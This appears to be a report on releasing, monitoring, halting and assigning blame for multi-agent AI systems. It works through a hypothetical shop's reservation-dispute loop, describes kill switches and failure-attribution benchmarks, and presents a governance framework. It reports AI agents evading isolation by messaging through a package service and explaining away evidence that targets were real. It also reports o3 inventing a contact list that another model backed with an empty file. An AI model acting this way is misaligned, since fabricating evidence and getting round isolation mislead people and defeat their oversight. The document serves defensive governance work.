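| System prompt | Tells the agent to stay within bounds | Short and generic |
| Second model that reviews risky actions | Available and recommended | Absent |
| Reasoning allowed per task | Limited | Far above the customer limit in some runs |
| Contact with other agents | Through an official tool | None intended, but possible through the package service |
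| Tasks | Set by customers | Some impossible, by accident |

The first four rows recorded choices that an engineer could have filled in from the configuration, but the last two needed a measurement. AISI has since added a check that agents can solve each task by the intended route.

The record should also compare the statements in the prompt with the facts. Anthropic told the models in its prompts that there was no internet access, and the models used this to explain away evidence that the targets were real. If the connection test does not confirm such a statement, the tester should correct the environment or the prompt before starting.

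Staff who respond to alarms need the record too. On 27 June, OpenAI's responders found agents using the package service as a message board but did not treat this as a reason to stop the run. If the record in front of them had stated that these agents must have no contact with each other, a single message would have shown them that the isolation had failed.

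## How should changes be released, watched and stopped?

Contact between agents was a fault in the ExploitGym test, but agents in normal use are supposed to interact, so changing one also changes the environment the others operate in.

Suppose a large online shop runs 1,000 copies of a front-desk agent. Each copy serves its own customers and can reserve stock for them. When two customers want the last unit of an item, the copies serving them decide between themselves who gets it. This happens 20,000 times a day. Under the current system prompt, a copy that loses a reservation offers its customer a substitute. Customers complain that the agents give up too easily, so the shop drafts a new line: "If another agent takes an item that your customer asked for first, reserve it again and explain why."

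The word "first" in the new line could mean either the customer who put the item in a basket first or the one who tried to pay first. These are different people in one dispute in a hundred, and two copies with the new line can then take the item from each other indefinitely. The shop's tests before release missed this because they paired the new prompt with the billing agent and never with another copy of itself.

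When the shop approves the line, it should record the exact text, the measurements that would lead to its withdrawal, and the person who can withdraw it. A Gradient Institute report for the Australian government, *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), recommends linking each agent's identity to a named owner who oversees its configuration and behaviour.

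### Checking every copy

A program should check that every copy runs the approved version. It can calculate a hash of each copy's settings, including the full prompt, the model version, the tools and the permissions, and compare it with the hash in the approval record. Any copy that doesn't match, or doesn't report, goes out of service. Knight Capital's eighth server would have failed this check. During a staged release, two hashes are valid, so the program also counts the copies with each.

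The hash has to cover the complete text that reaches the model, as the Grok case showed. It can't reveal a change in how the provider runs the model. To catch that, the shop can regularly send standard requests to every copy and compare the resulting actions.

A check at start-up also misses work already in progress. If the shop shuts down an agent that has started sub-agents, the sub-agents may keep running on old instructions. Reid and colleagues recommend that each agent pass a shutdown signal to its sub-agents and have a time limit in case the signal fails. They also describe a hypothetical purchasing agent authorised to spend $20,000. Its owner cuts the limit to $10,000 during a long negotiation, but the agent checked its authority only at the start and agrees to a price above the new limit. This resembles the AWS race condition, in which an Enactor relied on an old check. The remedy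 is to check permissions again immediately before each important action.

Once a release is complete, the shop should remove the old prompt from its live servers, along with any tools or permissions that only the old version used. It should keep a copy of the old version in an archive that the running agents can't read, in case it needs to roll back.

### What a staged release can miss

In a staged release, an operator gives a change to a small share of machines or users and extends it to more only if measurements stay normal. This works well for faults inside a single agent. If the new line made one answer in twenty wrong, the operator would probably notice within a day of updating ten copies.

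The fight over reservations needs two updated copies to meet. If 1 per cent of the copies have the new line and pairs form at random, both copies are new in only 0.01 × 0.01 of disputes, or one in 10,000. (The true figure is slightly lower, because a copy can't meet itself.)

| Copies updated | Disputes with one new copy | Disputes with two new copies | Endless disputes started per day |
|---|---|---|---|
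| 1% | 1.98% | 0.01% | 0.02 |
| 10% | 18% | 1% | 2 |
| 25% | 37.5% | 6.25% | 12.5 |
| 50% | 50% | 25% | 50 |
| 100% | 0 | 100% | 200 |

At the 1 per cent stage, only two disputes a day involve two new copies. The shop needs 299 such disputes for a 95 per cent chance of seeing one that never ends, and collecting that many would take about 150 days.

The mixed stages can also make the change look better than it is. Suppose each copy wins half its disputes under the old prompt, but a new copy wins 80 per cent of its disputes with old ones. At the 1 per cent stage, nearly all of a new copy's opponents are old, so it wins almost 80 per cent of the time and its customers are happier. After the full release, every opponent is new, and each copy again wins at most half its disputes. The new copies did better in the trial because customers whose agents had the old prompt lost more often.

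The shop can avoid much of this by putting the ten updated copies in a closed group, for example by giving them all the customers and stock in one region. If the group handles 1 per cent of all disputes, new copies meet each other 200 times a day instead of twice, and the 299 disputes take a day and a half. The shop still needs a mixed stage afterwards, because the closed group doesn't test how new copies deal with old ones. The group is also too small to reveal a fault that appears only when eighty copies interact.

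Other faults have a threshold. Suppose each message between agents goes to a random copy, and an old copy sends an average of 0.8 further messages in response while a new copy sends 1.2. If a share *p* of the copies is new, the average across all copies (the loop gain) is 0.8 + 0.4*p*, so exchanges keep growing once more than half the copies are new. Below that point every exchange ends, but the average length rises from 5 messages with no new copies to 6.25 with 10 per cent and 10 with 25 per cent.

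An engineer can use these averages to predict the failure. One divided by the average length equals one minus the loop gain, which falls in a straight line as the share of new copies rises. It is 0.16 at 10 per cent and 0.10 at 25 per cent, so it will reach zero at 50 per cent. The shop could stop the release at 25 per cent, before anything has visibly gone wrong. Real measurements would be noisier, and the line might bend, but a steady rise in the length of exchanges is a good reason to pause a release.

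### Measuring the exchange

In an endless dispute, each copy's log looks normal because every entry follows the prompt. It shows that another agent took an item, that the customer had asked for it first, and that the copy reserved it again and explained why. The fault is visible only when someone joins the two logs, so the software should attach the same case number to every message and action in a dispute.

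| Measurement | What an endless dispute looks like | What one copy's log shows |
|---|---|---|
| Messages per case | Hundreds instead of about five | A series of sensible replies |
| Repeated states | The item goes from customer A to B and back to A | Successful reservations |
| Work undone | Another agent reverses nearly every reservation | Completed tasks |
| Spending per settled case | Costs rise while the number of settled cases does not | Spending within the copy's own budget |

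The shop should look at the extremes as well as the average. Suppose disputes normally take five messages, and two endless ones produce 1,000 messages each in a day. Across 20,000 disputes, the average rises only from 5 to about 5.1, but the longest disputes are 200 times the normal length. Reporting old, mixed and new pairs separately also helps.

In mid-2025, agents misled each other through a shared record in the AI Village, a public experiment run by the non-profit Sage. Agents from several companies were organising an event. According to Reid and colleagues, OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts and asked Claude Sonnet to look it up. Sonnet created an empty file with a suitable name, and agents that later found the file took it as proof that the list existed. Four agents spent four days searching for the list, although people repeatedly told them it did not exist. An agent that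 finds such a file can reasonably treat it as evidence, so the error is hard to see in that agent's log. A record of who created the file, and from what source, would have exposed the error.

People also have to respond to the measurements. If every endless dispute goes to a person who needs five minutes to settle it, the 25 per cent stage creates about an hour of work a day and the full release nearly 17. Reid and colleagues recommend setting a maximum workload for reviewers and slowing or pausing agents when cases exceed it. They also suggest inserting known errors among the real cases to measure how many the reviewers catch.

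### Rate limits, circuit breakers and kill switches

A rate limit caps how often an agent can do something. The shop could let a copy reserve the same item at most three times an hour, which would slow a dispute without resolving it. A circuit breaker stops an activity automatically when a measurement crosses a threshold. If an item changes hands six times in an hour, the stock software could freeze it and pass the dispute to a person. A kill switch halts a system's actions at once, even when the system is misbehaving. The shop could use one to withdraw every front-desk copy's permission to reserve stock.

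All three controls should be in the stock software, where the agents can't change them. A message telling an agent to stop is not a kill switch, because the agent has to read it, interpret it correctly and comply. A control that depends on the failed system, as many of the AWS repair tools did, is not a kill switch either. The people on duty need authority to use the switch without waiting for a meeting, and the shop should test it during a quiet period.

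For resources that several organisations share, Reid and colleagues suggest responding in steps, from slower access to a pause of the whole system. They add that the thresholds should be secret so that agents can't learn to stay just below them. But an honest partner that doesn't know the thresholds can't design its agents to keep clear of them or prepare for a pause. A reasonable compromise is to publish what a pause will do and keep only the exact thresholds secret.

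### Why stopping one agent can disturb the others

Suppose the shop discovers the fault at the 25 per cent stage and immediately halts all 250 updated copies. If the 1,000 copies were working at 80 per cent of their capacity, the remaining 750 must now work at 107 per cent. Their queues grow, and customers who get no answer send their messages again. The billing agent may also keep sending a halted copy requests to confirm an order.

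Restoring the old prompt avoids the loss of capacity but causes other problems. If a copy promised an item to a customer under the new line, the promise is still in its conversation history, but with the old prompt the copy gives the item up at the next challenge. If the billing agent has already charged the customer, the rollback doesn't return the money. Reid and colleagues recommend saving the agents' state during long tasks so that an operator can return to a point where everything worked, but this doesn't undo what other agents and customers did in the meantime. Rolling back also creates mixed pairs again, and at Knight Capital a rollback spread the fault to healthy servers.

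The shop can reduce the disturbance by withdrawing the change in stages. It first freezes the disputed items and holds any charges for them, because acting on those items or charging for them does the most damage. It then gives the old prompt to new conversations and has a person review the unfinished ones that contain a promise. While a copy is unavailable, a simple program tells other agents that the copy has paused and when to try again, so that they don't treat silence as a refusal or keep asking. Finally, the shop runs the version check again, because a copy that kept the new line would win most of its disputes and probably draw no complaints.

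### Finding the agent and the step at fault

To repair the fault, the shop has to find out what caused it. Several research groups have tested whether language models can do this by reading the logs of failed tasks. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Who&When benchmark, which contains 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems. For each failure, a method has to identify the agent responsible and the step where it made the decisive error. An error is decisive if correcting it would have turned the failure into a success. If there are several such errors, the earliest counts.

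The main tests used GPT-4o. When given the whole log at once, it identified the right agent in 53.5 per cent of cases and the right step in about 9 per cent. Giving it one step at a time raised its accuracy for the step to 14.2 per cent. Random guesses, averaged in the same way, would score about 21 per cent for the agent and 12 per cent for the step, so the whole-log method was worse than guessing at finding the step. In the longest logs, with 93 to 130 steps, every method's accuracy for the step was close to zero.

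People also found the task hard. Three experts spent about 84 hours labelling the failures, or 27 minutes per failure, and were unsure of 15 to 30 per cent of their labels. The automatic methods were more useful when their results were combined across many failures. In the one system with enough failures to compare, all of them correctly identified the agent most often at fault, which may be enough to show a developer where to start.

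Part of the difficulty was missing information, because the logs contained what agents wrote but not what they had received. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, estimate that a developer could not reliably find the cause of at least 21 per cent of the Who&When failures from such logs. They collected 220 new failures with complete records and measured how much the extra information helped:

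| Information available | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Agents' outputs only | 54% | 17% |
| Complete records | 66% | 30% |
| Complete records, and the ability to re-run the system | 67% | 33% |

These figures assume that the investigator has the correct answer to the original task. Without it, as in most live failures, the scores with complete records drop to 59 and 26 per cent. The results are not directly comparable with those for Who&When, partly because Chen and colleagues assign blame differently. If one agent makes a mistake that another is supposed to catch, they blame the agent that failed to catch it.

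Other work from 2026 reports progress on the original benchmark. *StepFinder* (2026) claims to identify the faulty step more accurately than earlier methods based on language models, with much less computation. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports the best step accuracy among the methods it compares, but all of them are still much better at naming the agent. This gap matters because, as *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) points out, an agent may act many times in one log, so a method can name the right agent but the wrong action. *Who Broke the System?* (2026) tested several methods with a small Qwen model and found that many of their guesses for the hand-built system were more than 30 steps from the actual error.

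Even if a method scored perfectly on these benchmarks, the shop wouldn't know what to repair. An endless dispute between two copies would have ended if either had given way, so both made a decisive error by the Who&When definition. Under that rule, the blame then falls on whichever copy took the item back first, although the other had the same prompt and would have done the same. Reid and colleagues use the term "diffuse causation" for harm that emerges from many individually reasonable actions, and conclude that it can't be attributed to anything narrower than the whole set of agents involved.

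The shop can find the cause more quickly because it knows which copies have the new line. At the 25 per cent stage, about 11,250 of the day's disputes are between old copies, 7,500 are mixed and 1,250 are between new copies. If twelve disputes are endless and all twelve are between new copies, chance is a very unlikely explanation. An engineer can then give either copy the old prompt and replay one of those disputes. If the dispute ends, the new line is the cause, whichever copy acted first.

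### When agents have different owners

So far, one shop has controlled every agent. Reid and colleagues distinguish three tiers according to the minimum set of rules that binds any two agents that meet:

| Tier | Who sets common rules | Who can halt the agents | Controls that remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singular governance | One organisation | That organisation can halt all of them | All those described above |
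| Federated governance | Several organisations by agreement, or a platform they all use | Each organisation can halt its own, and a platform can pause exchanges that pass through it | Common message formats, shared logs, joint tests, monitoring across the platform, waiting periods before a deal takes effect |
| Open environments | Nobody, though some owners adopt voluntary standards | Each organisation can halt only its own | An owner's limits on its own agents' permissions, spending and rate of action, and human approval of important decisions |

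An organisation can misjudge its tier. If a customer sends a personal AI agent to a shop's chat window, the shop is dealing with an agent it can't inspect or halt, even though it controls every agent it installed.

Under federated governance, an organisation can't see the logs or settings of a partner's agents, so it can't check their versions itself. Members can agree to provide verifiable statements of each agent's model and permissions. They could also agree to announce prompt changes in advance, so that a partner doesn't mistake the effect of someone else's release for a fault in its own. The agreement has to define terms as well as a common message format, because a field called "deadline" can mean the date of dispatch to one organisation and the date of delivery to another.

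In an open environment, the most dependable controls are those an owner applies to its own agents, such as treating every incoming message as untrusted, capping what an agent may spend, and stopping an agent that acts too often. No one can watch the whole population or order every agent to stop. Reid and colleagues note that a halt across several platforms would need an organisation to convene the operators, which no standards body has done, and that it is unclear what legal protection an operator would have for triggering one.

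Limits that owners set separately can also do harm when many take effect at once, as they did when trading firms individually paused during the flash crash. If hundreds of companies set their purchasing agents to stop at the same sign of trouble, sellers could lose their customers within seconds. Different thresholds and gradual slowdowns would make this less likely, but no one in an open environment can require companies to use them.

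Reid and colleagues base their framework on published research and discussions with companies, and they do not measure how well the controls work. They report that few organisations had deliberately connected agents across business functions by mid-2026. Their advice for a single organisation therefore draws on more experience than their account of open environments, which includes failures that nobody has yet observed at scale.

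### Who answers for the result

An agent can't pay compensation or lose its job, so Reid and colleagues argue that a responsible party should answer for each agent's actions, the business process it carries out and the limits on it. Within one organisation, they recommend assigning these duties in advance instead of relying on an investigation to find who was at fault. The results on failure attribution support this, because an organisation that relied on a language model to find the faulty step would usually get the wrong one. In the shop, the person who owns the front-desk prompt answers for the endless disputes, whichever copy started them.

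The agreement between organisations has to specify who bears a loss, who settles a dispute and what counts as evidence. Each organisation can sign the record of its own agents' actions and add it to a shared log that nobody can secretly alter. Signing commits the organisation to its version of events, though it doesn't prove that the actions happened. Without shared logs, each side may have a complete record showing that its own agent behaved correctly.

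In an open environment, there may be nobody to hold responsible. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, security researchers could identify only about 17,000 human owners behind more than 1.5 million agents. If an agent with no traceable owner tricks the shop's agent into a bad deal, the shop will probably bear the loss. Reid and colleagues leave it to lawyers and regulators to decide how existing law applies when many agents contribute to a harm and no single action was decisive.
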